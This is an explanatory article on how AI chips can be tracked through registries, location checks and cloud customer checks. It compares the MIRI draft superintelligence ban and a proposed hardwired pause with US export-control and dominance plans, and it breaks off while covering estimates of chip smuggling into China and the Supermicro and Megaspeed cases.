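# Tracking AI chips: one infrastructure for a global halt and for national dominance

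## What are chip registries, location checks and cloud customer checks?

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running large AI models. The most capable models need thousands of these chips working together in a data center. Few companies can make them and few buyers can afford them in bulk, so governments can track them more easily than software or data. Three tracking measures recur in policy proposals. A *chip registry* records the owner, location and transfers of individual AI chips. *Location verification* is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. *Cloud customer checks* require companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are and who owns those customers. Banks have similar duties, known as "know your customer" (KYC) rules.

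People with opposed aims want these measures. A *halt plan* is a published plan for states to agree to stop developing AI beyond a set level. One example is a 2025 draft agreement to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in most fields.

A *dominance plan* is a published plan for the United States to keep or widen its lead over China in AI. The word "dominance" comes from the US government. An executive order of January 2025 makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025), and the government's *AI Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance".

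American officials now also use "super intelligence", written as two words, for AI in general. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order gives SI the existing legal definition of AI and does not require agencies to revise older documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, followed the order in its November 2026 announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*. The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in that announcement are the ordinary AI chips that data centers already rent out.

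### Why regulators look at hardware

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost and nobody can recall the copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is different, and bases the case for governing AI through its chips on four properties: outsiders can detect large collections of chips, the holder can withhold them, anyone with access can count them, and very few firms can produce them.

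Large AI data centers can be detected by their size and the power they use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip the field uses as its standard unit of comparison, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The buildings can cover several football fields and need permits and power connections. But an operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image of one does not show whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers.

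Anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent time on it, so its holder can refuse access. The crudest way to shut a user out is to disconnect the network or the power. Chip controls are less effective against a leaked model than against one that has not yet been trained, because a finished model is a file, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training it did.

Counting chips is easier than measuring other inputs to AI, such as research talent. Chips have published specifications, whereas a regulator would have to estimate a rival's research talent from indirect measures like citation counts.

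Sources disagree about how well these properties hold against a determined cheat. A 2023 introductory article in the magazine Asterisk considered whether developers could escape notice by spreading a training run over many small machines. It estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, while the same run on AI chips cost less than $1 million by 2023. That difference is a good reason for a company watching its budget not to try this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes a harder opponent, a state willing to spend billions of dollars on secretly breaking an agreement. Such a state could accept the inefficiency and link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise inspectors to track chips from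 the factory onward and rely less on searching for hidden data centers. They want governments to treat chips as seriously as nuclear material, but note that a lost chip is hard to find because it looks like any other computer part from a distance.

### One chip's path from design to data center

A chip starts at a design firm, most often Nvidia, which held over 90% of the market for data center graphics processors (GPUs) in figures Sastry and colleagues collected for 2021 to 2023. There is no physical chip to track yet, but the designer can record the model, its performance and the manufacturer it has hired.

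That manufacturer is usually TSMC, in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print circuits onto silicon. In 2020 TSMC did about 90% of contract manufacturing at the finer scales that AI chips require, and Samsung did the rest. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. A registry could create its entry for each chip at this stage, because manufacturers already give chips unique numbers, which are relatively hard to remove, according to the Asterisk article.

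The plant sends the silicon to a packaging and testing company, which joins it to its memory and removes defective pieces. It makes most sense to count working chips after this step. A server maker then fits the chips into machines, commonly eight to a machine. Buyers order servers and rarely loose chips, so unless the server maker records which chip numbers went into which machine, the registry loses track of the chips when they leave the factory. A foreign-made AI chip that falls under US export rules stays under them after it is built into a foreign-made server, as the National Law Review explained in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

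Another record comes from the monthly reports that sellers must now file on certain sales to five countries where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. The National Law Review's summary doesn't mention serial numbers. If that summary is complete, BIS could not tell from the reports alone which chip went where.

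The chips end up in a data center, whose owner may install them, rent them out, move them, resell them or scrap them. A government can ask for records there too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers in the country will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Outside China, a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, own most of the data centers that can train large models.

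ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and the large cloud companies are therefore the bottlenecks. A rule that binds them covers most of the world's advanced chips, and the United States can regulate Nvidia and the cloud companies directly. Sastry and colleagues warned that the market shares could change. A registry that relies on TSMC's output would also omit chips from a manufacturer that refuses to report.

### FLOP, TPP and H100-equivalents

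Chip policy uses three units. A *FLOP* is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. *TPP*, or total processing performance, measures a chip's capability, and American export rules set their limits in it. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 (990 × 16). *H100-equivalents* express the capacity of a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s that would match it.

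The limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access (the use of chips in someone else's data center over a network) shows how the units convert. It stands at 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16,000 TPP per chip = 750 H100-equivalents

The Vanguard USA gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Total FLOP also depends on how long the chips run. At full speed for 30 days, 750 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though real clusters run well below full speed. A regulator who knows only the number of chips can work out the largest training run those chips could support in a given period, but not whether anyone has carried it out.

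### What an export control does

An export control is a legal rule that requires a company to get its government's permission, called a license, before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. BIS writes and enforces these rules for AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations. An applicant tells BIS what it wants to send, to whom and for what use, and BIS approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions.

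BIS can still allow exports that require a license. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses a license unless the applicant can show a reason for an exception; under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application. In January 2026, BIS moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but exporters still had to apply. A government can therefore use the same licensing process to stop a trade or to permit and monitor it.

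The current chip controls date from October 7, 2022, and BIS expanded them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They apply to buyers as well as destinations. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a license to supply a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that this rule covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A seller shipping to Singapore must therefore find out who owns the buyer, which creates an ownership record that a registry could use.

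One sentence of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mission statement commits the agency to both "an effective export control and treaty compliance system" and "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". BIS administers the American regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention as well as the rules meant to preserve an American lead.

### What each measure can show

A chip registry needs little new technology. Its keeper would record each chip's number, owner and location, and owners would report every sale and any chip that breaks or goes out of service. Scher and Thiergart judged that a government could set one up in less than a year. States already keep comparable records of cars and nuclear material. Registering existing chips would be harder than registering new ones, because millions of AI chips were already in use in late 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central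 record of them. The Asterisk author thought a government agency was the most plausible keeper and an international agency another possibility.

Every registry entry is a claim by an owner. If a company reports 5,000 chips in Johor and then trucks half of them across a border, the registry will still list all 5,000 there until somebody checks. It also doesn't show whether a buyer is a front for someone else.

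Location verification checks whether chips have been moved from their registered site. Inspectors can visit the building, compare a random sample of chips with the registry and leave cameras to check that none are removed. Alternatively, servers at known locations can send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can make a different device reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips secure enough to resist a capable state were at least two years away. Both methods show where a chip was at a given time, but not who was using it.

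That gap matters because most AI developers rent their chips. A registry could correctly name a cloud company as the owner, and a location check could correctly find the chips in that company's building, while a customer on another continent used them to train a model. Cloud customer checks identify the customer and its ultimate owners. American export law long left sales of computing capacity unregulated. BIS had advised that they were not covered because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The remote-access rule of November 2026 departs from that advice. Even a careful provider sees only its own customers, so a developer who splits an order among several providers, using a different company name with each, may look small to all of them.

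A separate task, *chip-use verification*, is checking what a chip is computing, above all whether it is training a large model. The Asterisk author suggested that owners of many chips declare their training runs in advance. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of their work, which a regulator could compare with the declaration. Developers have a strong reason to resist, since the contents of a training run are their most valuable secret. Scher and Thiergart described a method in which a data center accounts for enough of its chips' working hours that the rest are too few to hide a forbidden run. But they found that most of the methods they surveyed, for this and other tasks, needed years of further research. Without such a method, an inspector who finds 750 H100s at the right address, rented to a customer with a verified name, cannot tell whether the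 chips are training a new model or answering questions for users of an existing one.

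## What would a superintelligence ban need to know about chips?

A government helping to enforce a ban on superintelligence would need to know where every large group of AI chips is, who controls it and whether anyone is training a new model on it. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a detailed plan for gathering this information, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet and offer the draft as a long-term goal.

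### A coalition led by the United States and China

Article I commits each member to prevent the development of superintelligence in its own territory. For this to work, both leading countries have to join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

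An Executive Council decides policy by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body under it keeps the chip records, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Its director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is hard to fit into an agreement that China co-leads. One proposed model is Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

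### The limits on training

Under Article IV, developers may train models freely up to 10²² FLOP. They need approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. Models already in use when the article was written exceeded that upper limit. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Under the draft, any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. No agreement could recall those copies, but the limit would stop people from improving them substantially.

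To get approval for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report it in advance and give the technical body access to the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and inspectors representing China must be on site and agree to the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, though the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

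These limits apply to training runs, but a registry counts chips, so Scher and colleagues calculate how long a cluster of a given size would take to reach each limit, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. The last column shows how long after the agreement takes effect they expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above each size.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
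|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The agreement covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s could reach the monitored level in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

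Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. A cluster must also be declared if it has more memory than 16 H100s. This rule is meant to stop developers from splitting a training run among many small sites. A company could keep two eight-chip H100 servers in its building without declaring them, but if it bought a third, it would have to declare all three.

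The American remote-access limit of 750 H100-equivalents is about 47 times higher. At the speeds in the table, a customer renting just under that amount could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 days.

### Declaring chips and moving them

Article V gives each member 120 days to find the covered clusters in its territory, register them with the technical body and place them in declared facilities. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. Members must update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, they must give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction, because someone could repair them.

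An appendix to the draft sets the slower timetable shown in the table, which gives authorities up to two years to find the smallest clusters. The deadlines seem to match the time that the smallest clusters in each size band need for a banned run, but larger clusters in the same band could finish one sooner. Owners must report all covered clusters on the first day, but someone who hid 900 H100s might escape notice until day 100 and would need only 13 days to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal also calls for governments to start locating clusters before the agreement takes effect, but only those above 1,000 H100-equivalents, so this early search would not cover the 900 hidden H100s.

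Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Satellite images and electricity data don't help much with small clusters. Sales records from chipmakers and server companies are useful to foreign inspectors even for clusters as small as 16 chips, but they won't show where smugglers took the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that Scher and colleagues think have reached China. A registry started years before an agreement would therefore help most with small clusters, which inspectors have few other ways to find.

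Owners keep their chips when they register them. Large data centers can stay where they are once their operators add security and monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move them into shared facilities and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate.

Inspectors then monitor the chips continuously under Article VII. Scher acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Owners must switch their chips off if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how they are used. Military and intelligence data centers may get less intrusive inspections, but their operators must still show that they are not training large models.

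If a member suspects that another is hiding a data center, it can request a "challenge inspection", and once the Executive Council approves, the suspected country has 24 hours to open the site. But the Council has to approve by consensus, so as drafted, China and the United States could each veto any inspection on their own soil. This is a serious weakness in an agreement between two countries that expect each other to cheat. The inspected country can also reject individual inspectors. If an inspection is blocked, the other side would have to rely on its own spies and satellites and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

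### Following new chips from the factory

Article VI extends monitoring to chip production, from the fabrication of processors and memory through packaging, testing and server assembly to installation in a declared facility. If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, the plant has to stop making AI chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, identifies two bottlenecks besides the familiar ones in chip design and fabrication. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and no company matches TSMC at packaging the chips on a large scale. A secret plant for frontier AI chips is unrealistic today because it would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. Theft during transport is a bigger concern, especially as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese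 plants, because China has begun to make its own AI chips.

Even if everyone obeys, newly made chips weaken the agreement over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a hypothetical pause that the United States and China begin in 2035 and end in 2040. Their AI models do not advance during the pause, but their stock of computing power grows. A country that cheated late in the pause would therefore need less time to reach the level at which both had stopped than one that cheated early, and the other country would have less time to respond. Article VI allows the Executive Council to cap yearly chip production for this reason. To set a useful cap, the Council would need to know how many chips already exist and how many go out of service each year.

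### Export controls on countries that stay out

The draft relies on export controls for states that do not join. Members need authorization to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and the technical body reviews these sales with a presumption of denial. Sales of other advanced chips to non-members also need authorization. Among members, chip sales have a presumption of approval, but every sale of chipmaking equipment needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. The draft is stricter about equipment because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a country that left the agreement could keep producing chips with its equipment for much longer.

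The precedents they cite include the controls that Western countries imposed on the Communist bloc during the Cold War and the current American controls on AI chips. A halt coalition would face the same problems with front companies and diverted shipments as BIS does now. But China, the main target of the American controls, would help run the controls under the draft and could buy chips from other members.

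Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how the chips are used. The proposal keeps a ban on such rentals in reserve. It also allows members to respond to a forbidden project with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware. Members could take these measures against non-members, whose data centers they would know about mainly from intelligence, so a mistake about what a data center contains could lead to an airstrike.

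### Other plans built on a compute cap

The MIRI draft develops an idea that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put into treaty form in 2023. The main provision of their *International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power, to be enforced by a new international agency. Inspectors would need to know where large clusters are to enforce such a cap, and the MIRI draft describes in much more detail how they would find out.

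*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, covers more than computing power. It called for a ban on superintelligence for about 20 years, national licensing of advanced AI development and a treaty to spread the rules internationally. It also proposed prohibiting certain dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to improve other AI systems. Counting chips does not reveal a model's capabilities, so a regulator under this plan would also need to examine the models.

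According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), halt plans generally limit access to large quantities of advanced chips or monitor how people use them. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan with much the same parts as the MIRI draft: a cap on training, monitored data centers, checks on chip use, tracking of production and limits on research.

### The hardwired pause

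In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", which would build the halt into the chips. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarized the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only do inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or perform tasks. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more.

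Training needs certain operations that inference does not, and an inference-only chip restricts them, Holliday explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Designers could also make chips that run only approved models. The most extreme version has one model's weights, the numbers set during training, built into its circuits. Such a chip can't train a new model, because training works by changing those numbers. Companies already make chips for single models, but few customers want one when a better model is likely to come out within months. During a pause, new models would no longer make these chips outdated.

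Under the MIRI draft, inspectors have to watch what ordinary AI chips are doing for as long as the ban lasts. In a hardwired pause, they could check a chip's design at the factory and worry less about its later use. They would still have to find all the existing training-capable chips, so a chip registry would matter most in the first years, while those chips are still around.

The two plans also differ on how much cheating they can tolerate. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that nobody may ever detect someone training a small model on a single computer. They argue that going well beyond a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, and that a cheater would have to convince the world that all those chips were doing inference. If that is right, inspectors could ignore clusters thousands of times larger than 16 chips. But the argument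 covers only models well beyond the current frontier, and it assumes that training methods don't become much more efficient.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its plan. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience to cooperate for so long. The pause might not last if governments don't make a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. Inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. More efficient training algorithms would make cheating easier to hide, and the companies that own the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulate them. On the question of patience, the paper argues that the two countries would be playing a repeated game, in which the losses from the agreement's collapse could exceed the quick gain from cheating. That argument is weaker if a government believes superintelligence would give it a permanent advantage, because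 it would then not expect to need the other side's cooperation again.

### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Better algorithms threaten every plan that limits computing power. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that trend continued, a dangerous model that took 10,000 H100-equivalents to train today would take only 16 in about six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

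Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Inspectors who read the code for an approved training run might also notice a forbidden technique.

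They concede that a small group working on a completely different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers. No chip registry would reveal such a group. How long chip tracking can support a ban therefore depends on how well governments can restrict research, which is harder to verify.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to keep using. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that it was not obvious those models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that current models already speed up development of their successors significantly. *The Closing Window* considers existing systems safe enough to use without monitoring. But it argues that if developers created a catastrophically dangerous model before the halt, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, and even small clusters that could run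 the model would have to move into monitored facilities.

### Is the limit too low?

A limit of 16 chips would affect universities and small companies that have no plans to build superintelligence. It also seems at odds with a text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that the MIRI draft takes as its starting point. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says that doing something dangerous with the algorithms of August 2025 would take so many chips that governments could easily find them.

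The low limit makes more sense as a safety margin. Nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and algorithms will probably improve before and during a halt. *AI Breakout Time* adds that stronger models would help a country that cheats finish the remaining research faster, so other countries would have less time to react if the halt began when models were more capable.

Enforcement is the harder problem. Scher and colleagues admit that a limit of 16 is likely to be challenging to enforce, yet they say it may have to fall to 8. *How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic and finds no cluster size at which production tracking stops working. That may hold for new chips, but for chips already sold, a limit of 16 would depend heavily on honest reporting, at least at first.

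### No agreed way out

The MIRI agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a field of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) with a record of success over many years, and a development project under global monitoring, but the articles contain none of these conditions. Any amendment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long the safety problems will take to solve, and that governments should prepare for a long halt even if they later decide a shorter one is enough.

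A country that wants to leave early must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must either send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves or make them permanently unusable. The authors acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons program. The authors mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Neither would affect a cluster that the departing country had never declared.

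## Why do plans to outpace China want chips tracked?

A dominance plan also limits computing power, but only China's. Its supporters assume that a developer with more computing power can train better models. American companies design the best AI chips, and companies in friendly countries make them, so the United States can decide who gets them. Refusing to sell them to China slows Chinese developers only if the chips sold elsewhere stay with the buyers that BIS approved. Sellers have relied mostly on paperwork to ensure this, and several hundred thousand chips have probably reached China anyway. Supporters therefore want someone to track the chips after the sale.

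### Does China need American chips?

Chinese developers had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips by 2025, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The count includes only models whose training hardware is public. It shows that China depends on foreign chips, but also that its developers obtained enough of them, legally or not, to train the other 20.

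CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favors chip controls, claims that China gets more than 90% of its AI computing capacity from the West. It says that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, makes 200,000 AI chips a year. Chinese demand for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, was about 1.8 million a year. The figures seem to date from 2025, so Huawei's output may have grown since.

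The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known early version of the dominance argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he wanted an American lead wide enough to leave time for safety work. He attributed recent progress in roughly equal parts to more computing power and better algorithms. Withholding chips from China does not protect the algorithms, and Aschenbrenner worried most that Chinese spies would steal algorithms and finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories. He also wanted the largest data centers built in the United States. Tracking chips in other countries played little part in his plan.

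More efficient algorithms undermine a dominance plan less than they undermine a halt. In a race, American developers can use the same improvements on more chips, so they can stay ahead even as Chinese models get better.

### What the AI Action Plan asks for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) made location verification part of American policy. Under the plan, the Commerce Department, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council are to work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips. The plan sets no deadline and requires nothing of chipmakers. Officials want to confirm only that a chip is not in a "country of concern", so a chip licensed for Johor would still pass the check if it were moved to Penang.

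The plan also calls for a new joint enforcement effort by Commerce and intelligence officials. They would watch for countries where diversion is starting and step up end-use monitoring there, checking that buyers use the chips as promised. This monitoring is most needed in high-risk countries where BIS has no export control officer.

The White House expects allies to adopt the American controls and not sell China anything that American companies are barred from selling it. If they refuse, it is prepared to use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology. It also wants new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines, because existing rules mainly cover complete systems. It prefers to arrange such controls among groups of willing countries rather than rely only on multilateral treaty bodies.

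The enforcement section does not propose a chip registry or mention rented computing, the route that BIS tried to close in November 2026.

The White House plan also calls for exporting American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Otherwise, it argues, those countries will buy from rivals. This makes tracking more important, because chips sold to each new foreign buyer can be smuggled elsewhere. In March 2026, Representative Brian Mast's committee approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to build in safeguards against smuggling. Mast argued in *UNANIMOUS*, a statement released by Bill Huizenga's office, that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military won't end up with them.

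CNAS (2025) raised a different problem, that the plan's public call for "dominance" conflicts with asking allies to build on American technology. Some foreign governments were already anxious about their dependence on American cloud providers.

### What think tanks ask for

CNAS made more specific proposals a month before the White House plan. It wanted exporters to notify BIS whenever a controlled AI chip leaves the country, moves on to another country or changes owner. BIS could require this under its existing powers. The notices would contain much of the information a registry needs, at least for exported chips.

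CNAS also wanted chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could require foreign owners to repeat this proof periodically as a condition of the export license. The results would identify individual smuggled chips and the exporters that sold them.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, focuses on chips' journey from seller to buyer. Its paper *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, government-approved shipping companies that report to BIS, and digital shipping documents that are harder to forge. These measures would help most before delivery, while the location checks that CNAS wants would continue afterward.

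Part of the trouble may be a lack of money. CNAS compared the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, with BIS's yearly enforcement budget of about $55 million. It supported the White House's request to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. It also suggested rewards for whistleblowers, modeled on a Securities and Exchange Commission program that has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. A better-funded BIS might catch more smugglers without new technology, so the failures so far don't prove that chips need built-in location checks.

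### How many chips have reached China?

CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year. It wrote that the number would ideally be in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI lab needs. It later estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

CNAS reached that figure with a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They warned that this data was patchy and probably unreliable. The median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

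*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates the same quantity in two ways. Epoch first listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists had described diverted or missing chips, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the total up to allow for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells and added an allowance for chips that never pass through a vendor, which gave about 700,000. A weighted blend of the two estimates has a median of 660,000.

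| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but the estimates are not independent. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed from CNAS for its vendor calculation.

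Epoch's first estimate also depends heavily on two cases that no court has fully resolved. The alleged diversions on its list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The cases involving the server maker Supermicro (141,000) and the cloud company Megaspeed (111,000) make up 89% of that total.

The other large uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had found about 25% of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Without the discount for false claims, the listed cases would imply a total of about 350,000 H100-equivalents if 80% had been found, and 2.8 million if 10% had. Epoch AI says it cannot confidently choose between the two on the available evidence.

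Even so, the median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China and roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time, but only about 3% of the world's total. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A registry with reliable location checks would help replace these modeled estimates with a count.

### The Supermicro case

Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the Justice Department announced on March 19, 2026 that it had charged three people linked to Supermicro with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Supermicro said it had cooperated with investigators and was not a defendant.

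Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges.

The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers in the alleged scheme. The only figure prosecutors gave for servers arriving in China was $510 million worth in April and May 2025. They also alleged that most of the servers eventually went there, and Epoch assumes that between half and all of them did.

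Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS expanded its chip controls. They also allege that Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China. If that is true, an official's visit was no more reliable than paperwork. A location check on the chips themselves would not have depended on Sun's word.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

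The Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch quotes. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites, about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

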